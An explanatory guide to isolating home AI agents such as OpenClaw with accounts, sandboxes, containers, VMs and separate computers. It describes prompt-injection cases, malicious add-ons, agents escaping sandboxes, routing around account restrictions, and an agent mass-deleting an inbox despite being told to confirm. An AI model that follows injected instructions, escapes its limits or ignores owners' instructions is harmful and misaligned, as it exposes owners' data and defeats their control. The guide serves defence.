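# Isolating an AI system on its own computer or inside a shared PC: sandboxes, firewalls, permissions and physical shutdown

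## The parts of an AI system and what can go wrong on its computer

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands or sending mail. The model is the trained network that produces the text and the decisions. By itself it can only answer, but once someone connects it to a mail account and a hard disk, its answers can lead to changes on a computer. The owner has to choose that computer, which can be the PC the household already uses for everything else or one used only for the agent. In either case the owner can add barriers: a sandbox (an enforced limit on the files, processes and connections a program can use), network filters, restricted accounts, and a switch that cuts the power.

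One example household is enough to compare these measures. Its laptop holds family photos, tax documents and a browser that stays logged in to a bank and a webmail account. There is also an empty spare mini-computer, and a home router connects both machines to the internet and to each other. The owner wants an agent that reads the mail and edits documents, and first tells it to "sort my inbox".

### How one request travels

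*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a request of this kind through OpenClaw and similar agents. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that people run on their own machines and connect to mail, calendars and chat apps. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to tools, files and accounts. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it broadly, as everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. The broad sense suits questions of isolation better because it includes the software that needs a computer to run on. The host is that computer and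 its operating system.

"Sort my inbox" then goes through roughly these steps:

1. The owner types the instruction, perhaps in a chat app on a phone. The harness checks whether it may accept messages from this sender.
2. The harness assembles a text for the model. The text contains the instruction, the earlier conversation, a description of each available tool, and the agent's memory, meaning notes saved in past sessions such as "newsletters go in the Reading folder".
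3. The model returns a request to use a tool, say "list the unread messages".
4. The harness runs the mail tool, which logs in with a credential: a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account.
5. The harness adds the result, including the text of the messages, to the text from step 2 and gives the whole to the model again. The model returns its next request, "move these twelve to Reading", and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.
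6. The harness sends the owner a closing message, and the agent may save new notes to memory.

The model only produces text. The harness carries out every action on the mailbox, using whatever access it has on the host. So for most of what follows, the harness's location matters more than the model's.

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the harness reaches it over the internet. A local model runs on the user's own hardware.

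| Part | With a hosted model | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's servers | The host, or another machine in the home |
| Harness and tools | The host | The host |
| Credentials | The host, including a key for the model provider | The host |
| Memory and conversation logs | The host; the provider receives whatever the harness sends | The host |
| The mailbox | Mail provider's servers | Mail provider's servers |

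The rows below the first hardly change. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, a standard installation stores login files and full session transcripts in a folder in the user's home directory, and any program that can read that folder can read the transcripts.

Some products move the harness to the provider's servers as well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that when the company's model, Claude, runs code inside its chat site, none of that code runs on the user's machine and the files last only for the session. The drawback is that the agent cannot reach the documents on the laptop, and working with those is a large part of what this household wants it to do.

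A local model keeps the text of the mail at home, and OpenClaw's *Local models* guide rates local-only operation as the strongest option for privacy. But to run an agent comfortably, it recommends at least two fully equipped Mac Studios or comparable graphics hardware, at about $30,000 or more. A single 24 GB graphics card can handle only lighter prompts, and slowly. A spare mini-computer can run the harness, but probably not a model the guide would recommend for this work. In practice, the household will use a hosted model on either machine, and the text of its mail will go to a provider.

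Households that do buy the hardware still face privacy and security risks. The guide advises keeping hosted models configured as fallbacks, so an owner who chose a local model for privacy has to make sure that the harness does not switch to a provider without notice when the local model is down. Local models also lack the provider's safety filters, and small ones are easier to mislead.

### Why the agent has its user's rights

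Operating systems assign rights by user account. On Windows, as the security vendor Netwrix explains, an agent starts as a child process of whatever launched it and inherits that process's access token, the record of what the account may do. Windows has no separate permission level for AI programs, so the agent and every helper program it starts can open whatever the user can open.

User Account Control is the Windows feature that asks before a program gets administrator rights. When it is on, an administrator's everyday session runs on a token with reduced rights, and the agent inherits that token, according to Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents*, the manual for another vendor's product. Netwrix oversimplifies by writing as though the agent got full administrator rights at once. The difference matters little for the household, because the tax documents and the browser profile belong to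 the owner's ordinary account, and a program running under that account can normally read or delete them without administrator rights.

The harness and its settings determine whether anything narrows these rights. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which its developers call intentional, and its sandbox stays off until the user turns it on. Microsoft, by contrast, announced separate accounts for agents in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). These accounts start with few permissions and gain access only to what the user shares. A preview version, described in Microsoft's *Experimental agentic features*, gives each agent its own Windows session and, typically, access to a set of known or shared folders.

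It is unclear how many people set up such a barrier. For *SideKernel*, a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 currently ran a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Prasakis recruited them through a professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and calls the results anecdotal. The respondents were mostly engineers, a third of them in security. I expect typical home users are less likely to run a sandbox, but that can't be confirmed from this survey.

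### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a mistaken action, in which the agent misreads what the owner wants and does damage that nobody intended. For example, an agent told to delete newsletters might also delete a school's notices because they come from a bulk-mail address. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a similar incident involving Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began mass-deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. Her instruction was only a chat message, and nothing in the software enforced it. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* reports that in November 2026, Singapore's cyber security agency and two other public bodies advised consumers to set permissions in the app's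 settings because agents may not follow chat instructions consistently.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In Anthropic's example, an email in the user's inbox tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address, and a vulnerable model complies. The weakness is in step 5 above, where the owner's instruction and the stranger's email end up in the same text and the model has only its judgement to tell them apart. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way.

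An attacker can reach the agent through web pages, attachments and files already on the disk, as well as through email. The security firm Forever Security reported finding a file disguised as engineering notes on a customer's computer, with instructions for the agent to install malware and give away login tokens. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

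Newer models resist most single attempts at prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on its own model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try and about 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The second figure is more relevant to an inbox, since anyone can write to it as often as they like. OpenClaw's developers say that prompt injection "is not solved".

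The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that sorts and answers mail has all three from the start.

Users extend agents with add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills and plugins, and an attacker can publish a malicious one. For example, a free "receipt sorter" could sort receipts but also copy the browser's saved logins to a server abroad. The add-on's own code does the copying, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model. Microsoft's security researchers compare installing a skill to installing privileged code. Pirch and colleagues count over a million skills on marketplaces. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones, which is a small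 share but includes only those it had found by then. OpenClaw scans plugins before installation and by default blocks those with critical findings. A plugin that passes runs inside the harness's own process, with access to everything the harness can reach.

The last failure involves no attacker and can happen even when the agent understands the task. The agent crosses a limit because the limit is in the way. Suppose the owner asks it to finish a shared document that its own account can only view. The browser on the laptop is still logged in as the owner, so the agent edits the document there, and the restriction on its account has no effect. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Agents have also got past barriers that people did build.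 Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that escaped theirs and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Better models therefore do not eliminate this failure and may make it more common.

Any of these can outlast the session in which it began. Changes that survive a restart, such as a scheduled task or an altered line in the agent's memory, are called persistence. If an email with injected instructions gets the agent to save the note "copy all invoices to this address", the harness loads that note at every start, even after the owner deletes the email.

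### The host boundary and the network boundary

Prasakis treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the reason for its behaviour. This makes sense for anyone designing a barrier, because a locked folder has to stay locked whether the agent is confused, deceived or merely persistent. On this basis Prasakis defines two boundaries, south and north.

The southern boundary, called the host boundary, separates the agent from the rest of the computer it runs on and protects that computer's owner. If this boundary is sound, a misbehaving agent cannot install malware on the computer or delete files outside the folder it was given.

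The network boundary, the northern one, separates the agent from every other machine, whether on the internet or in the next room. It protects the owner's data by keeping the agent from sending out what it can read, and it protects other people, whose machines a hijacked agent could attack. It also has to handle incoming traffic, because attackers can reach the agent's computer through the network.

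Pirch and colleagues draw another boundary inside the agent software, between the core of the harness and the things the model can use directly. Many agents of the OpenClaw type lack this boundary, so the model's requests, the tools, the memory and the file access all operate with the same level of trust. A household cannot easily fix that, but it can strengthen the two outer boundaries.

The computer the agent runs on determines what each boundary has to protect. On the laptop, the agent shares a host with the tax documents and the logged-in browser, and only the host boundary separates it from them. If the owner moves the agent to the mini-computer, the host boundary there has little to protect. The laptop is now another machine on the network, and its safety depends on the network boundary, meaning the router's rules and whatever the laptop accepts from other devices on the network. The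 move achieves little if the laptop shares its folders with the whole home network without a password.

Neither boundary protects the mailbox much, because the mailbox is on the mail provider's servers and the agent logs in with a valid credential, since its job requires access. Limits on the account and the credential are a separate kind of measure.

### What isolation can change

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and instructions influence what the model tends to do. Isolation limits the damage by restricting what the agent can reach, but it does not improve the agent's decisions.

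In an internal test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 repetitions, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only barriers would have prevented this, by blocking the transfer or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

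For the same reason, a second computer gives only limited protection. An agent on the mini-computer is just as likely as one on the laptop to mistake school notices for newsletters or follow an instruction hidden in an email. As long as the network boundary holds, it can't reach the photos and bank login on the laptop, but the mail is as exposed as before.

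## Running the AI on an everyday PC: accounts, sandboxes and virtual machines

The owner can separate the agent from the rest of the laptop in several ways, some of which come free with the operating system. The methods differ mainly in how much the agent still shares with everything else on the machine.

The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, which checks each request before carrying it out. User accounts, sandboxes and containers depend on that check. A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer with its own kernel, so a program inside it sends its requests to that kernel instead. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly.

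| Arrangement | What enforces the limit | What the agent still shares | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user account | Only the harness's own settings | Everything the owner's account can open | Nothing has to break; one bad command is enough |
| Separate user account | The kernel's file permissions | The kernel, the network connection, folders open to all accounts | A folder with loose permissions, or a flaw that gives an ordinary account administrator rights |
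| Operating-system sandbox | Extra kernel rules for one program and whatever it starts | The kernel, often the user account too | A rule that allows too much, or a kernel flaw |
| Container | The kernel, which shows the program its own files, processes and network | The kernel | A careless setting, or a flaw in the kernel or the container software |
| MicroVM or full VM | The hypervisor, the software that runs VMs on a physical computer | The hardware, and any folder, clipboard or login the owner connects | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices it provides |
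| Confidential VM | The processor and its firmware | The hardware | A flaw in the processor or firmware, or a physical attack |

### One account or two

An agent running under the owner's account has only the limits that its harness sets for itself. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, nothing separate protects those limits, so an attacker who takes over the part that reads email also controls the part that guards the files.

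NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before running it, but can't monitor or control what happens once that command starts another program. For example, the harness might block a command that deletes files but allow a script that deletes them. A rule in the operating system covers both, because both have to go through the kernel.

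A separate account is the simplest rule of this kind. Every file has an owner, and an ordinary account usually can't open another person's documents. If the household creates an account called "agent" and runs the harness there, the agent can't read the tax folder, however it phrases the command. It can still connect to anything on the internet and open any folder that the owner has left readable by everyone. An external disk may be readable by everyone too, so it is worth logging in as the agent once and trying to open the files that matter.

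Giving the agent its own account doesn't help much if it shares the owner's desktop. A program on that desktop can show a fake password window, send keystrokes to the owner's programs or copy the clipboard. A separate Windows session for the agent guards against this because, as Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains, the session has its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows also records the agent's activity under the agent's account, so the owner can tell which account changed a file.

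### Sandboxes in the operating system

An operating-system sandbox restricts a program more than its user account does. On Linux, the two main tools are Landlock and seccomp. With Landlock, a program gives up access to everything except a list of folders and network ports. Seccomp limits the kinds of request the program can make to the kernel.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for commands that AI agents run on a developer's own machine. It settles as much as possible before the command starts. Landlock enforces fixed rules, such as which folders the command may read, and seccomp blocks dangerous requests that Landlock does not cover. Other decisions, such as whether the program may connect to a particular address, have to wait until it runs. For these, seccomp pauses the request and hands it to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox.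 If the supervisor approves a connection, it makes the connection itself from its own copy of the address, because the sandboxed program could otherwise swap the address after the check. When neither layer can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

Sandlock needs no administrator rights, but it requires Linux 6.12 or later. It won't start on an older kernel, because it would have to run with weaker rules. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to a host that was not on the list, and all ten came out as the rules required. This is evidence that the rules work as written, but little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from many different customers on one machine.

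In the Sandlock paper's own preliminary timings, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and starting the same command in Docker, which is container software, took about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. The difference matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. An inbox agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so the household has no reason to choose a weaker barrier for speed.

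Two other features of Sandlock are more useful at home: it can hold back all file changes until the command ends, and it can let the owner keep or discard them. If the agent empties the photo folder by mistake, the owner can discard that change and keep the photos. This works only for files on the laptop, so Sandlock can't restore an email the agent deletes.

The second feature splits a task into stages with different rights. One stage could read the tax documents without network access and pass a summary to another stage that has network access but cannot open the documents. If a hidden instruction takes over either stage, the attacker gains only that stage's rights but can still tamper with the summary. Someone also has to find a sensible split, which is hard for a task like "answer my mail" because replying requires both access to the private message and a way to send.

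On macOS, the corresponding mechanism is Seatbelt, which has the kernel enforce a written policy for each program. Prasakis reports that the sandboxes built into four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build) share the host's kernel or rely on isolation within a programming language. Some owners therefore already have a barrier of this type. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open whether Seatbelt is too, because the answer depends on which attacks the owner expects.

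Windows has a newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). It came out in preview in June 2026 and, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, reached general availability on 7 October. The agent's developer lists the files, programs and networks the agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. There are four variants:

- Process containers are the lightest. On Windows they build on AppContainer, an existing Windows mechanism. The same settings work with Seatbelt on macOS and with Bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool, on Linux.
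- Session containers use the separate account and desktop described above.
- Linux containers run Linux tools on Windows.
- MicroVMs are still experimental.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three MXC modes. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the list doesn't permit. Learning mode does the same and also writes a report that helps a developer find out what the agent needs. Permissive mode records violations but doesn't block them. An agent left in permissive mode gets no protection from MXC, although the rest of Windows' security still applies.

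An agent can use MXC only if its developer has built in support. OpenClaw has done so, and Microsoft points users to a companion app for Windows. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the compatible tools and Anthropic among the developers expected to follow. Microsoft recommends microVMs for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. The household's agent reads bank letters and may install add-ons, so by that advice it should run in a microVM, the one MXC variant that isn't finished.

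### Containers and OpenShell

A container packages a program with its own files and shows it only its own processes and network. The host's kernel creates this separate view, and a flaw in that kernel affects everything that runs on it. On a Mac, however, Docker and similar products run their Linux containers inside a VM, so the containers share that VM's kernel rather than the Mac's.

Pirch and colleagues describe a group of products that leave the agent as it is and wrap it in a secure runtime, since adding security to an existing agent afterwards is difficult and error-prone. NVIDIA's OpenShell works like this. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how it handles an agent such as OpenClaw:

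1. The owner gives the gateway, the only part users deal with, a list of permitted files and websites and the credentials the agent will need.
2. OpenShell starts two separate environments, typically two containers. One holds the agent and a small helper program called the broker. The other holds a supervisor.
3. The broker limits the agent's file access with Landlock. It also uses seccomp to catch every attempt to open a network connection and passes each one to the supervisor.
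4. The supervisor compares the attempt with the owner's list. If the list permits it, the supervisor opens the real connection, adds the credential and passes the data back and forth.
5. An outer fence blocks every other route from the agent's container to the network.

The agent's container never needs the real credentials. But if the supervisor's container runs on the same kernel, an agent that takes over that kernel can reach the supervisor and its credentials, rules and logs.

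### Virtual machines, and one request for a private key

A VM runs its own kernel instead of sharing the laptop's. Even if the agent damages that kernel, it still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in a virtual device, such as the virtual disk, to reach the laptop. These have far fewer points of attack than a whole kernel. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs its customers' code in microVMs for the same reason. Prasakis's own sandbox, SideKernel, starts a fresh microVM with a small Linux kernel each time the user opens it. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, so the argument for its security depends on this design.

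A single request can show the difference. Suppose the laptop also holds a private key, a file that lets whoever has it log in to the server that hosts the family's website. Hidden instructions in an email then get the agent to request the file's contents.

In a sandbox such as Sandlock:

1. The harness starts a small program that prints files. Before the program runs, the sandbox gives the kernel its rules: the program may read the system's own folders and a folder called "Agent documents".
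2. The program asks the laptop's kernel to open the key file.
3. The seccomp filter looks at the kind of request. Opening a file is normal, so the request goes on.
4. Landlock compares the file's location with the permitted folders. The key is in none of them, and the kernel refuses.
5. The program prints "permission denied", and the harness passes this text to the model.

In a VM:

1. The harness, which now runs inside the VM, starts the same program.
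2. The program asks the VM's kernel to open the key file.
3. That kernel looks on the VM's virtual disk. The key was never there, so the answer is "no such file".

In the sandbox, the kernel can reach the key, and a rule protects it. A mistake in that rule, such as permission to read the whole home folder, would expose the key. In the VM, the laptop's kernel receives no request for the key, so no rule about it is needed. Even so, agents have escaped from both containers and VMs, according to Abdollahi and colleagues. A VM makes escape harder, but an owner should not rely on it alone to protect something irreplaceable.

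### Shared folders, forwarded logins and writable settings

Most owners will weaken the VM themselves long before anyone attacks the hypervisor. An agent in an empty VM can't edit the household's documents, so the owner shares a folder from the laptop. The VM's kernel then passes requests for that folder to a program on the laptop, which opens the files with the owner's rights. If the owner has shared the entire home folder, step 3 above ends differently, because the key is in that folder and the agent gets it without exploiting any flaw.

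SideKernel shares whichever folder the user starts it from. Prasakis warns that the agent may read, change or destroy anything in that folder. The user has to approve each transfer of other files in a window outside the VM. A household can get most of the benefit with any VM by creating a new folder, copying into it only the documents the agent should edit, and keeping a backup.

A forwarded login is less visible. People who work on remote servers often let programs in a VM log in using keys that stay on the laptop, which completes each login for them. The agent has no access to the key file, but while forwarding is on, it can log in to every server that accepts the key. At home, an owner who signs in to the browser inside the VM and turns on synchronisation may copy all their saved passwords into the VM, including the one for the bank.

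The third weak point is a settings file that the agent can change. Many programs read such a file every time they start, and some settings are commands. NVIDIA gives the example of the file that a Mac or Linux terminal runs each time it opens. If the agent can add a command to this file from inside its sandbox, the next terminal window the owner opens will run that command outside the sandbox, with the owner's full rights. Coding agents have similar files, which can contain "hooks", commands that run automatically on certain events. Hooks often run outside the sandbox even when the agent's other commands run inside it. These files can be in the project folder, which the owner is likely to share with the agent.

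A VM that starts fresh each time discards whatever an attacker left in it. SideKernel lets users save their installed programs and settings for the next session, but anything harmful in the VM when they save will come back too.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published a list of controls for coding agents. The team calls three controls mandatory because they stop the most serious attacks that begin with a prompt injection, and it recommends six more.

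| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Mandatory** | |
| Block network connections except to known destinations | An attacker could otherwise collect data or control the computer remotely |
| Block writing outside the agent's working folder | Files elsewhere can run commands outside the sandbox or survive a restart |
| Block writing to configuration files everywhere, including in the working folder | Hooks, add-ons and tool settings often run outside the sandbox |
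| **Recommended** | |
| Block reading outside the working folder | The agent has a harder time exploring the computer and finding secrets |
| Sandbox the whole programming tool and everything it starts, if possible under its own account | A sandbox around single commands misses hooks and start-up scripts |
| Use a VM or microVM | A flaw in the sandbox's kernel then does not expose the host's |
| Ask the user every time an action would break the rules | Approval of one action should not cover later ones |
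| Supply secrets from outside the sandbox | The agent should not hold passwords and keys itself |
| Clean or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Code and secrets otherwise pile up in it |

NVIDIA suggests four levels of access. Some critical files are off limits, and no user can override this with a click. Inside the working folder, the agent may read and write freely, except for configuration files. A short list of exceptions allows what particular tasks need, such as reading one specific key. Everything else is forbidden unless the user approves it case by case.

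The first level assumes a company whose IT department sets rules for its staff. At home, the same person sets the rules and clicks the approvals. The owner can imitate the company's separation of roles by setting the bans from an administrator account and using an ordinary account for daily work, so that lifting a ban at least requires a second password.

NVIDIA only recommends a ban on reading other files, so an agent under the three mandatory controls could still open the private key. NVIDIA's reasoning appears to be that a stolen secret does little harm if the network rules keep it from leaving. That works for a coding agent that needs to reach only a few known sites. But an agent that answers mail can send anything to anyone as part of its job, so the household should treat the ban as mandatory too.

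NVIDIA's list leaves out harm from wrong or manipulated answers, which the company regards as the user's responsibility. The list therefore doesn't help with an agent that misfiles the school's notices.

### Airlock: a second virtual machine for the rules

An ordinary VM protects the laptop from the agent, but the laptop's operating system can still read everything in the VM. In a confidential VM, the processor blocks the host's access to the VM's memory. This alone does little for the household, which is worried about the agent inside. If the agent and its supervisor share one confidential VM, an agent that takes over the VM also controls the supervisor.

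In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues proposed using two virtual machines (VMs). Their design, Airlock, puts the agent and its tools in one confidential VM and OpenShell's supervisor in another. The agent's VM has no usable disk or network card. It has two virtual devices, one for files and one for connections, and the second VM operates both. If the agent tries to read the private key, its kernel has to pass the request to the second VM, where a policy checker refuses it. This still works when the agent has taken control of its kernel, because it can't reach the software that makes the decision.

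The second VM also keeps the credentials and a log. It sends the log entries to an online ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after its entry is safely stored. If an agent also breaks into the second VM, the rules and credentials are compromised, but the ledger still holds the earlier log entries, except for a few seconds of file activity and other minor records.

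All this works only if the processor, its firmware and all the software in the second VM, from its kernel to the policy checker, are sound. The user also has to write the right rules and supply the credentials through a secure route. Airlock does not rely on the agent's VM or on the host's operating system and hypervisor, so its file and network rules should hold even if the laptop is infected.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, attacks that only stop the system from working, wrong answers by the agent, and misuse of services the agent is allowed to use. Hidden signals between the agent and the host are harder to send but still possible, and data on the disk needs separate protection. The most important exclusion for the household is misuse of permitted services. If the rules allow the agent to send mail, Airlock does not stop it from mailing an invoice to the wrong person.

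Airlock is a prototype. No commercial processor with the Arm features it needs was available, so the researchers checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board, with those features imitated in software. They call the timings approximate. Versions for the Intel and AMD processors used in most Windows PCs are future work and would require those companies' cooperation.

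For most file operations, performance fell by at most 14%. But for small writes that a program forces onto the disk immediately, as databases do, throughput fell by 35% and the typical delay rose to 2.5 times the original. Connections between the two VMs carried 51–70% less data per second than connections within one VM, although very short messages travelled slightly faster between VMs.

The loss is much smaller in actual use. The researchers gave OpenClaw twelve benchmark tasks and ran each six times, with and without Airlock. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 without, an increase of 7%. Work on the board itself slowed by a third, but the hosted model accounted for more than 70% of the total time. The online log added another 3.6 seconds. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the agent took different steps from run to run, so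 the 7% is a rough figure. If it holds on real hardware, hardly anyone would notice the delay.

### Who uses a sandbox

A household could set up a VM today without special hardware, but many technical users still don't. In Prasakis's informal survey of 80 people, only 38% of the 68 agent users ran a sandbox. Prasakis expects the real share to be significantly lower because the sample leaned towards people who care about security. The figure also depends on what counts as a sandbox, because seven of the 35 people who said they had never used one explained that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient.

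Twenty-one of those 35 had never considered it. Eleven knew of no good option, nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Most never got as far as a technical problem, so a sandbox that is on by default would probably help more than a better manual.

The 33 current and former sandbox users reported different problems. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked setting up all their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine current users had no significant difficulties. Of the seven who had stopped using sandboxes, six said the security was not worth the effort. The numbers are small, and most of the answers came from a list that Prasakis wrote while planning a competing product.

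The complaints concern shared files, logins and open network routes, the same connections that weaken a VM. SideKernel removes much of the annoyance by connecting these automatically, but this somewhat weakens the VM's separation from the Mac. For instance, when a program in the VM offers a network service, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac without asking, so a hijacked agent could offer a harmful one. Convenience doesn't always weaken separation, though. SideKernel keeps the user's Claude login outside the VM and adds it to requests on the way out, so the user doesn't have to log in again and the agent doesn't hold the credential.

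Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 practical tests, such as pasting a picture or keeping installed programs after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free product from Docker, each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and also ran the tests, which covered convenience for programmers, not resistance to attack. SideKernel runs Linux inside the VM, so an agent there can edit a shared document but can't operate the household's everyday Mac programs.

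## Running the AI on its own computer

If the owner moves the agent from a VM on the laptop to the spare mini-computer, the agent and the laptop no longer share a processor, memory or disk. An attacker who has taken over everything inside a VM could reach the laptop's disk through a flaw in the hypervisor. On the mini-computer, the same attacker could reach the laptop only over the network, and only if the laptop accepts a connection.

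Moving the AI to its own computer also cuts off its access to the owner's saved browser passwords, logged-in bank and webmail sessions, clipboard and files, all of which an agent running under the owner's account could use without breaking in. But setting up the new computer in the usual way restores much of this access.

### What Microsoft and OpenClaw advise

In February 2026, Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. Anyone who needs to try it should use a dedicated VM or a separate device that nobody uses for daily work. Microsoft adds four conditions:

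- The agent gets accounts and tokens of its own.
- It works only with non-sensitive data.
- Someone regularly checks its saved instructions for rules that nobody added.
- The owner reinstalls the system regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves strangely.

Microsoft wrote this guidance for companies and recommends its own security products alongside it, but the conditions don't depend on those products. The second condition is a problem for a household, because an inbox full of bank letters and school notices is sensitive data. NVIDIA is just as strict about running agents on its DGX computers, telling users to choose a fresh device or VM and never connect personal accounts. Such rules suit an experiment, but an owner who wants real mail sorted has to break one of them, which makes the others more important.

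Reinstalling is easier with a backup, and Microsoft describes two kinds. One copies only OpenClaw's workspace folder, which holds the agent's working state but not its credentials. The other copies the whole OpenClaw folder, including the credentials, so it needs as much protection as the machine itself. After a suspected attack, the owner should read the saved notes before restoring them.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* is mainly about who may use the agent. The gateway, the always-running part of the harness that receives messages, should serve one person or a group of people who trust each other. Each person or group should preferably have their own user account, computer or rented server. Everyone who can message the agent shares its access, so if the owner's son can write to it, he can ask it to read his parents' mail. Giving him a second agent on the same gateway doesn't help, because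 by default an agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent there.

OpenClaw's *macOS VMs* suggests a small rented Linux server as a cheap way to keep an agent always on, and a Mac mini or Linux box for people who want full control and a home internet address, since many websites block data-centre addresses. It suggests a macOS VM for people who need Mac-only features such as iMessage or want strict isolation from their everyday Mac. It does not give isolation as a reason for using a separate computer.

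### The run on Mac minis

Many people have bought a separate computer for an agent this year, though apparently not always for security. In March, CnTechPost's *China's OpenClaw frenzy turns Apple's Mac mini into scarce commodity* (2026) described buyers in China who bought a shop's entire stock at once. The outlet attributed this to OpenClaw working best on a Mac. Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up* (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, partly blamed shortages on people who wanted to run agents and other AI tools locally, speaking on an earnings call at the end of April.

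Apple has since begun marketing the Mac mini for this use. When Apple (2026) announced a new Mac mini in August, its hardware chief called it an "always-on agentic device". Apple also lists OpenClaw and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, among the apps to run on it. The new Mac mini's faster AI chip makes little difference to an agent whose AI model runs on a remote server.

Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap single-board computers, recommends running OpenClaw on a standalone device for safety, because an agent on the main computer has deep access to that computer. In the project that follows this advice, however, the agent gets the login to a second Raspberry Pi and builds a wedding photo booth on it over the network. This was reasonable because the second device was freshly installed. But if the household gave its agent the laptop's login in the same way, anyone who controlled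 the agent could log in to the laptop.

### What joins the two computers again

Connections other than a login can also undo the separation, and most are conveniences that owners turn on without thinking of the agent.

| Connection | What an attacker on the mini-computer can do with it | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Home network | Try to connect to the laptop, the router and every other device | Turn off file sharing and remote login on the laptop; put the agent on a separate part of the network |
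| Synced cloud folder | Read, change or delete its files, including the laptop's copies | Sync one folder that holds only the agent's documents |
| Shared Apple, Google or Microsoft account | Depending on the settings, read files, photos, messages and saved passwords | Create a new account for the mini-computer |
| Remote desktop | Operate the laptop, if the program allows connections in that direction | Allow connections only from the laptop to the mini-computer |
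| USB drive | Leave a harmful file that the owner later opens on the laptop | Carry only plain documents, and scan them first |
| OpenClaw node | Run commands on the laptop | Don't pair the laptop |

OpenClaw itself sets up the last connection, which is to a node. A node is a second computer that the owner pairs with the gateway so the agent can run commands there. OpenClaw treats the gateway and its nodes as one zone of trust, so commands on a node also run without approval by default. If the owner pairs the laptop so the agent can use its browser, the harness is on one computer but the agent acts on both.

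Synced folders are risky because the sync service copies changes on either computer to the other. If the agent deletes a tax document from the mini-computer, the service deletes it from the laptop too, although many services keep deleted files for some time. The service can also copy harmful files to the laptop, and settings files that contain commands are especially dangerous.

A shared Apple account connects the machines in less obvious ways. The contents list of the Apple guide containing *If you don’t see a login window when you start your Mac* includes features for copying and pasting between devices, handing off tasks and receiving text messages on a Mac. Copying and pasting between devices can bring back the shared clipboard that the second computer was supposed to remove, so a password copied on the laptop may be available to paste on the mini-computer.

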